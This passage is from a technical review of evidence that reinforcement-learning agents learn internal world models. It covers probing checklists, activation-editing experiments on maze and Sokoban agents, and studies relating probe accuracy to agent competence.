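- OpenVLA's activations should contain the action it is about to choose, since choosing actions is what it learned to do. The next image depends on how the arm moves, so a probe could read the action and predict the change even if the network represented none of the action's effects. A baseline probe given both the embedding and the action would test this explanation.

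The probes also learned only what tends to happen when the arm behaves as usual, whereas a transition function covers even actions the arm would not choose.

The study's description of the training also needs correcting. Molinari and colleagues say that OpenVLA learned by policy-based, model-free reinforcement learning, and conclude that such training can produce an implicit world model. Their background section names the method as *behavioural cloning*, which they count as a special case of policy-based reinforcement learning. In behavioural cloning, a network learns to copy a demonstrator's actions and receives no reward. *OpenVLA* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, confirms that it learned from 970,000 robot demonstrations. The model's largest component was a language model already trained to predict text.

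We therefore can't conclude from the study whether reward alone produces a world model. Demonstrators usually know what their actions will do, and a network that copies them could learn some of what they know. At most, the results suggest that imitation, together with earlier training to predict text, gave OpenVLA some information about what would happen next.

### IRIS and DIAMOND: networks trained to predict

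Zhang studied IRIS and DIAMOND, two simulators whose training does require a model. They learn to predict the next frame of a video game so that an agent can practise inside them. In IRIS, a tokenizer compresses each frame into 16 symbols, and a transformer predicts the symbols that come next. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Zhang recorded 10,000 frames each from Breakout and Pong and took the correct positions from labels made by Anand and colleagues. The table gives the R² of linear probes in Breakout at the best layer of each simulator.

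| | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A linear probe can recover the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly from raw pixels, so near-perfect results from the simulators are no evidence that they computed either one. The ball's position is also visible in the pixels, but a linear probe can't extract it from them, so the simulators have converted it into a form the probe can read. In IRIS, most of this conversion happens in the tokenizer, before any prediction. The tokenizer alone gives an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raises it only to 0.85.

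Even a perfect score would not support the good regulator claim, because the designers trained both simulators to predict. The study is more useful as a check on the method. If a probe recovers the state from a network that must represent it, the same probe's failure on a model-free agent is stronger evidence that the agent does not represent the state.

Training to predict doesn't guarantee an accurate transition function either. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three kinds of agent with learned world models on simple physical tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They held out whole episodes and compared each probe's error with that of a control probe trained on shuffled targets. Positions were easy to decode, with errors of 0–7% of the control's in most conditions, while velocities were harder, at 3–22%. Yet when the models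 worked from images, their predictions for the pole and cart drifted from the real motion within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. In another test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner the exact state and added noise only to its transition function. The planner's reward fell, even though probes still decoded the state perfectly.

### A checklist for the probe

1. Choose a variable that is hidden from the present observation, varies, and matters to the task.
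2. Hold out whole episodes, and whole layouts if they vary. Choose the layer on different episodes from those used for the final score.
3. Report balanced accuracy and recovery, along with the best score that the agent's observations allow.
4. Run the same probe on an untrained network, on the present observation, and on a simple record of the past. If the target is a future change, include the agent's action.
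5. Shuffle the labels between episodes, and add a control task that a memorising probe could solve.
6. Try both a linear probe and a small nonlinear one.
7. Train a network of the same design on the correct answers, with enough data.
8. Record both the agent's own play and random play.
9. Find out whether the network learned from reward, demonstrations or prediction, whatever the paper's title or abstract calls it.

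## Testing whether the agent uses what the probe finds

A probe that passes every item on the checklist shows that a variable is present in the agent's activations, but not that the variable affects what the agent does. A network may carry a variable over from its input, or compute it on the way to something else, without any later layer using it. This may be true of reachability in Dwivedi and colleagues' point-reaching agents.

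According to Claim 5, the agent uses its model to choose actions. Testing this requires an *intervention*, in which the researcher changes an activation and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.

### Editing an activation

For the robot that has to remember which of four drawers contains the key, a linear probe has one list of weights, p, for each drawer. To get a drawer's total, it multiplies each number in the robot's memory h by the matching weight and adds up the results. Its prediction is the drawer with the highest total. Adding a positive multiple of a drawer's p to h therefore raises that drawer's total.

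1. Choose episodes in which the key is in the top drawer and the probe reads "top".
2. Write down the prediction. If the robot uses this part of its memory, an edit towards "second drawer" should make it open the second drawer.
3. Edit the memory while the robot is in the corridor, so that the probe now reads "second drawer".
4. Let the robot carry on, and record which drawer it opens.
5. Repeat with edits of the same size in random directions.

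For the third step, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, use the smallest change that brings the reading up to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

Suppose the memory has two units, with h = (1, −0.5) and p = (3, 4), so the reading is 1. To raise it to 6, the formula adds (0.6, 0.8), an edit of length 1. A random edit of length 1 might instead add (−0.8, 0.6), which leaves the reading at 1.

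The random edits matter because any large enough disturbance can change an action. If random edits send the robot to the second drawer as often as the probe's edits do, the change in behaviour is not evidence that the robot uses the drawer information the probe found.

### A goal that researchers could move

Researchers can also replace some activations with those the network produced on a different input, which keeps each edited value within its usual range. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) with an agent that had learned from reward to find cheese in random mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere after training, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

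A layer about halfway through the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected them by eye and found 11 in which the high values followed the cheese. They then overwrote these 11 channels with activations from other mazes and checked the agent's preferred action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Across 200 mazes, that action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The changes in the second case suggest that the channels also carry a little information about something besides the cheese.

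Setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value often drew the agent towards the matching part of the maze, though this did not work for every location. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

Some edits worked in only one direction. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the agent's activations in a maze with and without cheese. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top right corner worked when added but not when subtracted. A researcher who only tried adding the cheese vector might have concluded that the agent did not use it.

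These edits show that the agent uses an internal record of where its goal is. The record has no information about walls or what a move does, and the cheese is visible in the input anyway. The record is therefore not a model of the maze, and the result gives little support to Claim 5. Later studies have intervened on something closer to a model, an agent's representation of its future moves.

### A model-free agent that behaves as if it plans

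Those studies use the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid, and can push a box but not pull it, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation of model-free planning*, gave agents a reward of 10 for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, with a small penalty for each step.

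Guez and colleagues' best-known agent, the DRC, is a recurrent network with three layers of memory. Before each move it runs through all three layers three times, in passes called *ticks*. It is not trained to predict the board, yet it rivalled agents with built-in models, coped with extra boxes, and solved more levels if it had to stand still at the start. In a copy that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, six such "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7%. Guez and colleagues took their agent's behaviour as evidence of planning, but behaviour alone could not rule out that it had instead learned a large collection of good habits.

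Sokoban is an awkward test of the good regulator claim. The agent sees the whole board, so decoding the positions of the boxes would not be evidence for the claim. The DRC's memory is also laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per layer for each square, so the designers supplied the map. But neither the board nor the memory's layout shows where the agent will push the boxes next.

### Decoding a plan, square by square

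In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed a DRC agent for two variables at every square. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the second is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each variable can be up, down, left, right, or never if the event doesn't happen in the rest of the episode. A researcher can determine the correct values only after the episode has ended.

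The linear probes read the memory at a single square or at a three-by-three patch. Bush and colleagues gave baseline probes the same squares of the raw observation. The table shows F1 scores for the agent's middle layer, averaged over the five values.

| What the probe reads | Agent's next step onto the square | Next push of a box off the square |
|---|---|---|
| Observation, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
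| Observation, nine squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Memory, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Memory, nine squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The baselines are weak, because a probe given only nine squares has no information about a target on the far side of the board, while the network has passed information across the whole board. The gap shows that each square's memory reflects more than its surroundings, but it does not yet show a plan, since any stage of a computation that ends in a choice of moves might help predict those moves.

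Bush and colleagues drew the decoded pushes as arrows on the board and watched them change from tick to tick. Chains of arrows grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at once, until they met. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a corridor where it would have cut the agent off from another box, and a few ticks later they followed a longer, workable route. In others, the arrows led two boxes to the same target until the arrows for one box switched to a free target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, a new route appeared. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows only sometimes changed.

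These examples come from levels built to display them, but broader measurements are consistent with them. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, the decoded plans became steadily better predictions of what it later did. They also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that has another box at its far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long and three when it was 14. A search that works back along the corridor a few squares at a time would produce this pattern.

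### Steering the plan

To test whether the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues made levels with a short route and a long one. The agent took the short route by default. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in another 200 they were for a box. The researchers made each set by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. At every step they added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's memory at the squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The control edits came from random probes scaled to a similar size. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the standard deviation across five probes.

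| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probes | Agent's path, random probes | Box's path, trained probes | Box's path, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The random edits did surprisingly well. A mean success rate of 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 is possible only if at least one of the five random probes succeeded in more than 60% of the levels. There are only two routes, so almost any edit that stops the agent taking the short one may send it along the other. The most convincing result is therefore the one for the box's path in layer 3, where the trained probes succeeded about twenty times as often as the random ones, compared with less than twice as often in layer 1.

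Another experiment is harder to explain as disruption, because the edits improved the agent's play. Bush and colleagues collected 200 levels with a corridor that could be blocked, none of which the agent could solve without thinking steps. Editing the plan so that the agent would enter the corridor, or push the box out of the way, made it solve levels it otherwise failed. The effect varied by layer, though. In layer 2, edits to the agent's path worked well, but edits to the box's path did no better than random ones.

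Bush and colleagues also looked at when the plan appears during training. They saved the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved with five thinking steps than without them. As the probes got better at reading the plan, the agent gained more from the thinking steps, and it gained reliably only once the probes could read the plan well. Many abilities improve early in training, so this timing is weaker evidence than the edits.

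### Harder levels and smaller edits

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a stricter test on their own DRC agent. They used standard hard levels instead of handmade ones, and counted how often an edit changed the agent's behaviour as intended.

| Variable | Probe's F1 | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next box push from a square | 0.86 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
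| Direction of the agent's next move from a square | 0.72 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 0.74 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 0.54 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

In the third row, a probe could read the next box about as well as it could read the agent's next move. Editing either reading rarely had the intended effect, so there is little sign that the agent used what the probe found.

The best-case figures are generous because the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any one worked without trapping the box. They added this measure because the agent tended to resist edits that would trap a box. This resistance is consistent with a plan that accounts for the walls, so the failure of such an edit is weak evidence that the agent doesn't use the plan.

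Both groups found a plan of box pushes that improves with extra computation and steers the agent. But edits to the agent's own path succeeded at least 90% of the time for Bush and colleagues and 7% of the time for Taufeeque and colleagues. Bush and colleagues edited every square of the short route at every step, in levels with two obvious options. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, and suspect that the rest of the memory still contained the old plan. When they stopped editing, the agent usually returned to a better plan.

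They also found evidence, without making any edits, that the agent uses its plan. The agent sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. The F1 score of the decoded plan, on a scale of 100, rose by 0.96 points per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 at matched moments elsewhere. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent apparently gave up reward for time in which its plan improved.

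It was less clear whether this amounts to search. Bush and colleagues thought it resembled a search that runs from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value.

### Reading the plan from the network's own channels

Some of the same researchers studied this network further in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) and found that they could read the plan without a probe. In 59 of the memory's 96 channels, a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. Wiping these channels' stored values from the previous tick cut the success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Wiping 37 of the 59, chosen at random, still cut it by 41.3%, so the number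 of channels wiped doesn't fully explain the difference.

They then compared editing the channels directly with the earlier best-case results for probes. Direct edits worked 86.3% of the time for box pushes, against 82.5% for the probe, and 53.2% of the time for the agent's moves, against 20.7%. They conclude that probes find a "predictive, not causal representation", because a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The results support this well for the agent's moves, but the gap for box pushes is within the margin of error. Edits to the channels that hold the very next action worked about 99% of the time, as expected for channels so close to the output.

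The weights that connect the channels explain how the plan grows. If a box is going to move right from one square, the weights raise the "right" value at the next square along, and other weights extend the path backwards from the target. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it. Where two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins. When Taufeeque and colleagues deleted the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. So competing plans do exist side by side, which the 2024 study could not establish. But the network usually picks whichever path connects to the target first, without comparing the paths' predicted rewards.

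These weights are the closest thing to a transition function in any of the Sokoban work. They encode which square a move in each direction leads to, and they prevent moves into walls. A probe of the activations would not find them, because the activations contain only the plan. The plan predicts where the boxes will go if the agent follows it, but not what would happen if the agent acted differently.

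### When an edit misleads

Edits can push activations outside the range the network normally produces. Bush and colleagues found that weak edits did little and strong ones reduced the success rate, and that editing more squares helped at low strength but hurt at high strength. A failed strong edit may only mean that the network stopped working properly. Researchers should report results over a range of strengths and choose the final strength on levels not used for the final test. They should also tune the random edits the same way, because tuning only the probe's edits would bias the comparison in the probe's favor.

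Editing one copy of a representation may have no effect even if the agent uses it, because the network can rely on other copies. The maze agent tracked the cheese in parts of the network that Mini and colleagues had not found, and the Sokoban agent's plan appears in all three layers. A failed edit is therefore evidence against use only if the researcher has looked for other copies and edited them together.

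An edit may also work in one network and fail in another that differs only in its random starting weights, or *seed*. The small deviations in Bush and colleagues' table come from five probes of one agent, so they don't measure variation between agents. In 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues found the same channels, path-extending weights and competition between directions in four more networks, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run. If edits succeed in only some networks, we can conclude that those networks use what the probe finds, but we can't tell whether the others do.

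### How far the Sokoban agent supports Claim 5

This agent learned a decodable plan from reward alone, and changing the plan changes its behaviour largely as predicted. That is much stronger evidence than a successful probe alone. It is less certain that the plan counts as a world model. Bush and colleagues call the agent's representations a learned "implicit" model because these encode future actions and some of the actions' consequences. Under the stricter definition, only the path-extending weights qualify, and they cover only part of the game's rules.

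The best test of that part would be to change what the network treats as the result of a push and see whether its plans go wrong in the predicted way. One experiment in the 2025 study came close to this. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but multiplying its path-extending weights by 1.4 let it hold longer paths together and solve a 40-by-40 level. The researchers predicted the improvement from their account of the weights, which is good evidence that the agent uses them.

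The results support Claim 5 for this agent, but they don't show that an equally good Sokoban player must work the same way. The game punishes short-sighted moves severely, and the DRC's board-shaped memory and repeated ticks suit a search that spreads from square to square. There is less evidence from other designs. Both groups report some signs of a plan in a ResNet, a network without recurrent memory, but most of Taufeeque and colleagues' other findings did not carry over to it. Bush and colleagues also have preliminary probing results from a simplified Pac-Man, but say it is still unknown whether a generic agent in a generic environment can learn to plan. To show that skill requires such a plan, researchers would have to test many agents of different designs and abilities and find one in all of the best agents.

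## Whether probe accuracy rises with competence

If a task requires a model, no agent should do well at it without one. An agent may still do badly even if a probe can decode the state from its activations, because it may not use that information well. The claim that competence requires a model therefore predicts that no agent will combine high performance with low probe accuracy. Any other combination is consistent with the claim.

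Researchers usually report a correlation instead, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It summarises all the agents at once, so it can be high even when a few agents fall in that corner, and low when none do. A correlation can also arise for other reasons. Performance and decodability both tend to improve with training time, as they did in the Sokoban agent, so they will correlate across *checkpoints* (copies of an agent saved at different stages of training) even if neither affects the other. An agent's skill also changes which states it visits, which in turn affects its probe score. And a hard task can lower both performance and decodability, so pooling easy and hard tasks can produce a correlation that is absent among the agents on any one task.

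### Memory and belief during training

In 2022, Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks by Q-learning and measured both quantities throughout training. In their T-Maze, the agent walks along a corridor to a junction, and only its first observation tells it whether the treasure lies up or down from there. In Mountain Hike, the agent climbs towards a peak with only a noisy reading of its altitude, and in a harder version it also doesn't know which way it is facing. They tried five kinds of recurrent network, with four training runs each.

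They knew the rules of each environment, so they could compute the correct belief at every step (approximately, with weighted samples, in Mountain Hike). To estimate its mutual information with the memory, they trained a separate network T to score pairs, each made of a memory vector and a belief. In a real pair, both come from the same step. In a shuffled pair, they come from different steps. T learns to score real pairs above shuffled ones by maximising

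average of T over real pairs − log(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

If memory and belief are independent, real pairs have the same distribution as shuffled ones, and this quantity cannot rise above zero. The highest value any T can reach is the mutual information, so the method estimates the mutual information from below.

In the maze with a 50-square corridor, a perfect agent is equally likely to be in any of 102 combinations of position and treasure side, so the mutual information can be at most log₂ 102 ≈ 6.7 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

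Yet a perfect agent needs to remember only one bit here, the side of the treasure, because its observations tell it whether it is in the corridor or at the junction. These networks probably remember more because of how they were trained. Q-learning trains a network to estimate discounted values, and the value of the best action grows from about 1.5 at the start of the corridor to 4 at the junction, so a network that estimates these values accurately has to track how far it has walked. Lambrechts and colleagues note that estimating values generally requires more information about the past than acting well does. The 5-bit minimum therefore applies to these networks, and a different training method might produce equally good agents that remember less.

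The next table gives the rank correlation between mutual information and reward, which compares the order of the two quantities.

| Task | All networks together | Each kind of network separately |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, 50 squares | 0.64 | 0.40 to 0.78 |
| T-Maze, 100 squares | 0.67 | 0.46 to 0.71 |
| T-Maze, 50 squares, 30% random moves | 0.64 | 0.37 to 0.66 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.59 |
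| Mountain Hike, unknown heading | 0.62 | 0.23 to 0.69 |

All 25 separate correlations are positive. But they pool measurements from different stages of training, when probe accuracy and competence were both rising, so training time may account for much of them. In the last row, the overall correlation is also higher than the correlations for four of the five kinds of network, so some of it reflects differences between networks.

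For one kind of network, Lambrechts and colleagues repeated the measurement on increasingly random behaviour. The mutual information was lower when the behaviour was more random, but it rose during training even when the behaviour was fully random, so the rise didn't come only from skilled agents visiting different states.

In the other experiment, they added one or four randomly drifting variables that the agent observes noisily and that affect nothing. As training went on, the memory generally lost information about these variables while gaining information about the relevant ones, so longer training did not simply make memories richer. This selectivity is consistent with Claim 4. In the T-Maze, however, one kind of network, the BRC, did not lose the irrelevant information, and with four irrelevant variables it also failed to earn a good reward. In the networks that succeeded, the information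 kept changing long after the reward had reached its maximum.

### Hidden automata with a known best score

Allchin measures both probe accuracy and competence on fixed scales. The paper is a single-author preprint on small tasks, most with 11 states or fewer, but its controls are unusually thorough. Each task is a hidden *automaton*, a machine with a few states that moves from one to another whenever it receives a symbol. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability one half, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees the symbols but never the state, and earns a reward of 1 if the machine ends in a winning state.

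In the parity task, the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even, and the agent wins if that number is even at the end. A perfect agent controls the last step half of the time and always wins when it does. It wins half of the remaining games, so its success rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Random play wins half of the time, or 0.67 of the best possible rate. For the other automata, Allchin computes the best rate by working backwards from the last step. The success figures below are shares of the best rate for each task, and the *probe gap* is the probe's accuracy minus the majority rate.

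The first experiment compares two training algorithms, A2C and the stronger PPO, which reuses each batch of experience for several limited updates. Each algorithm either credits every step equally with the final reward or gives less credit to earlier steps. Both tasks use the same recurrent network and five seeds. In the second task, the state is the remainder when a growing binary number is divided by three.

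| Algorithm and credit | Parity, success | Parity, probe gap | Remainder by 3, success | Remainder by 3, probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C, equal credit | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted credit | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, equal credit | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted credit | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

Task success and the probe gap rise together, and both depended on the choice of algorithm. Allchin wrote down the competing hypotheses before seeing the PPO results, then gave up an earlier conclusion that a reward at the end of the episode cannot teach an agent the state. Training time also mattered on the remainder task, where five times as much training raised A2C's success from 0.51 to 0.95 and its probe gap from 0.02 to 0.34. The same extra training had no effect on parity.

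To vary task difficulty, Allchin trained PPO on remainders after division by larger numbers. Allchin also trained agents on both the reward and the true state.

| Divisor | Success with reward alone | Probe gap | Gap as a share of the gap after training on the true state | Extra success from training on the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.99 | +0.03 |
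| 5 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.52 | +0.26 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.61 | +0.36 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.55 | +0.25 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.31 | +0.43 |

Across these six rows, the rank correlation between success and the probe gap is 0.54, or 0.77 if we replace the gap with the share in the fourth column. The raw gap is a poor scale for comparing tasks because it cannot exceed 0.5 with two states but could reach about 0.9 with 11. Both correlations partly reflect difficulty, since larger divisors tend to make it harder to win and to keep count.

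The last column is more informative, because it comes from changing what the agent learned. With a divisor of 11, training on the true state nearly doubled success, from 0.46 to 0.89. The reward-trained agents therefore fell short in large part because they lacked state information.

### 153 automata and the corner that should be empty

Allchin then generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and trained five agents on each. Supervised networks of the same design again learned the state almost perfectly. Allchin counted the state as recovered if probe recovery averaged at least 0.5 over the five seeds.

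| | State recovered | State not recovered |
|---|---|---|
| At least 85% of the best success rate | 26 | 2 |
| Less than 85% | 21 | 104 |

Agents did well on 28 automata, and the state was decodable for 26 of them. It was also decodable for 21 automata on which agents did not do well. This is roughly the pattern to expect if competence requires the state, though the two automata on which agents did well without a decodable state are possible exceptions.

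The exceptions need careful reading because a recovery just below 0.5 still leaves much of the state decodable, and an average over five seeds doesn't show whether the state was recovered from the best-scoring seeds. The 85% mark can also be easy to reach, since Allchin's selection rule could admit automata on which random play already reaches about 90% of the best rate. When Allchin rescaled success so that random play scored zero, only 13 of the 47 automata with a recovered state passed the mark, down from 26.

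The count of 106 failures is fairly robust. A nonlinear probe gave the same result for 103 of them, and a linear probe on random play gave the same result for 102. Raising the recovery threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the total from 86 to 116.

Most of the failures involved *permutation automata*, in which no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. Parity is one, because a 1 swaps even and odd and a 0 leaves them alone. An early symbol affects the state for the rest of the episode, so the agent has to keep track of the state from the beginning. By contrast, a number's remainder when divided by two depends only on its last digit, so the agent can forget the earlier ones.

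| | Automata | State not recovered | State recovered, success below 85% | State recovered, success at least 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

Allchin suggests that the difficulty is learning from a reward that comes only at the end. In parity, a single random symbol after the agent's action makes even and odd equally likely, so an agent that hasn't yet learned to respond to later symbols gets no signal about whether its action was good. Assuming the agent does not respond to later symbols, Allchin proves that the upper limit on the learning signal halves with each extra step between the action and the end, so ten steps shrink it about a thousandfold. An agent that reacts to later symbols can escape the problem, so the proof does not rule out learning. It also largely fails to explain the 20 failures on other automata.

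The proportion of failures also depends on how Allchin chose the automata. The hardest group was permutation automata that the agent can barely steer. These would make up about 1% of a random sample of suitable automata, but they made up 65 of the 153. Outside the generated set, agents failed to learn the rule for checking product barcodes, which is a permutation automaton. They learned all seven automata that Allchin extracted from business and hospital records, none of which were permutation automata.

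### A decodable state that doesn't lead to success

In one task, the agent has to make the sequence end in 1000. The probe gap was 0.62, yet agents reached only 41% of the best success rate. The state depends on just the last four symbols, so a memory that keeps recent input would reveal it. Across all of Allchin's hand-picked tasks, the shortfall in success had a rank correlation of only −0.29 with the probe gap. Among the nine tasks where agents fell at least 25 points short of the best, the probe gap ranged from 0.03 to 0.65. Behaviour alone would not show whether an agent lacked the state or had it and used it badly.

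Allchin also edited the memory of agents on a similar task (ending the sequence in 101) so that the probe would decode a different state. Across five seeds, the edits changed the agent's preferred action to the right one for the new state in 4–47% of cases, compared with 4–7% for random edits. In two of the seeds, they did no better than random edits. Agents with the same design, task and training can therefore differ in whether they appear to use a state that is decodable on average. In seven agents that Allchin had also trained on the true state, the edits worked in 32–68% of cases, compared with 0–21% for random edits.

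Changes to a task can also shift the two measures by different amounts. Allchin varied the remainder-by-five task and trained new agents on reward.

| Change to the task or training | Success | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| An extra action that leaves the state unchanged | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| An extra symbol that reveals the true state on 10% of steps | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| The same symbol, with training to predict it | 0.93 | 0.47 |

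The extra action raised success by 39 points but the probe gap by only 10, because an agent that can hold the machine in a winning state has less need to keep counting. The extra symbol sometimes puts the state into the input, which makes a high probe score less impressive. The first row also shows how much seeds matter, since it comes from three seeds, while the five seeds in the earlier table averaged 0.72 on the same task.

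### The same test on a language model

As a feasibility check, Allchin ported the task to Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. The model reads each step as text and answers with one token, so it can't use written reasoning to hold the count outside its activations. The 3-billion-parameter version started with some of the state already decodable. After eight symbols, a probe for the remainder after division by five had a balanced accuracy of 0.61, compared with 0.20 by chance. After 24 symbols, the probe's accuracy was near chance.

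Allchin then used PPO to train this version on short sequences with a divisor of seven. Five of six runs reached about the best possible success rate at some point. Four of those five later fell below random play, and the fifth fell back to its earlier level. Allchin probed 12 copies of the model, including the original.

| Copy of the model | Success | Probe's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.21 | 0.87 |
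| One run at its peak | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| The same run, 15 updates later | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Another run after its collapse | 0.06 | 0.78 |

Across all 12 copies, the rank correlation between success and probe accuracy is about −0.07. Much of the state was already decodable after pretraining, and reward training then changed performance without a matching change in decodability. Probe accuracy on a pretrained model should therefore be compared with accuracy on the same model before reward training, because chance is far too low a baseline. None of these runs produced an agent that earned a high reward while its state was undecodable.

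### Other systems, with and without reward training

In research on image encoders, probe scores can closely predict performance. In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) pretrained encoders on recordings of Atari games without any reward. They froze each encoder and trained a small network on it by Q-learning, on nine games with ten seeds. They also trained linear probes on the encoder to predict whether a reward was occurring and which action an expert would take.

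Across the nine setups that Zhang and colleagues list, the rank correlation between probe score and final game score is 0.93 for the reward probe and 0.39 for the expert-action probe. The reward probe is a useful shortcut because it runs in ten minutes, while a full training run takes 8 to 12 hours. But neither probe decodes the state. Because the encoder is frozen, the network on top can't recover what the encoder leaves out, so we should expect the encoder's quality to limit performance. The results don't show what reward training would have put into the encoder.

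*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) reports an even closer match between probe accuracy and competence in networks that solve Rubik's Cubes. Some networks first learned to predict the colour of every square after a series of random moves. All then learned to copy optimal solutions, and finally practised with a reward of 1 for each solved cube. The study included 41 networks per cube size, which differed only in the amount of colour prediction. On the standard 3×3×3 cube, the linear correlation between probe accuracy and the share of cubes solved was 0.96 before reward training and 0.98 after it.

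Most of that relationship existed before the networks received any reward. Reward training raised the share of cubes solved from 12.1% to 18.5% in networks with no colour prediction, and from 38.3% to 44.4% in those with the most. Both gains were about six points, and across all 41 networks the correlation between gain and probe accuracy was only 0.35. On the smaller 2×2×2 cube this correlation was 0.80, and reward training helped far more when the network had first learned the colours. Gupta and colleagues get higher correlations, 0.84 and 0.94, by leaving out the seven networks with the lowest probe accuracy, which they argue behave atypically for other reasons.

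As in Allchin's experiment with the true state, Gupta and colleagues controlled how much state information the networks learned, and performance rose with it. That is better evidence that the information helps than any correlation among finished agents. But networks with more colour prediction also had more training in total. When Gupta and colleagues instead divided a fixed amount of data between colour prediction and learning moves, the networks did best with about one eighth of it used for colour prediction. They did worse with more, because less data was left for learning moves.

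Probe scores can also stay almost constant while performance changes greatly. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, studied a system that plans with a trained simulator. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and a predictor estimates how a series of actions would change that list. The planner compares many series of actions and prefers those whose predicted result is closest to the encoded goal image. No part of the system learns from reward.

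In PushT, a simulated task of pushing a block to a target, success rates ranged from 49.3% to 92.7% across four versions with different extra training objectives, but the R² of the state and action probes differed by at most 0.03.

As an invented example, suppose the encoder stores how far the block and the robot's arm are from their goal positions, in centimetres. One plan leaves the block 1 cm away and the arm 10 cm away. Another leaves the block 5 cm away and the arm 1 cm away. A probe can read the block's position perfectly in both cases. But the straight-line distance to the goal is about 10 for the first plan and 5 for the second, so the planner chooses the second plan, even though it leaves the block farther from its goal.

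Wang and colleagues therefore measured how well the planner's ranking of random plans agreed with the plans' real results. The rank correlation was 0.28 for the weakest version and 0.41 to 0.42 for the others. Differences in this correlation explain only part of the difference in success, since two versions with nearly the same correlation succeeded 64.0% and 92.7% of the time. Similarly, the reward of Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's planner fell although its state stayed perfectly decodable.

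| Study | What learned from reward | What the researchers measured | Relation to performance |
|---|---|---|---|
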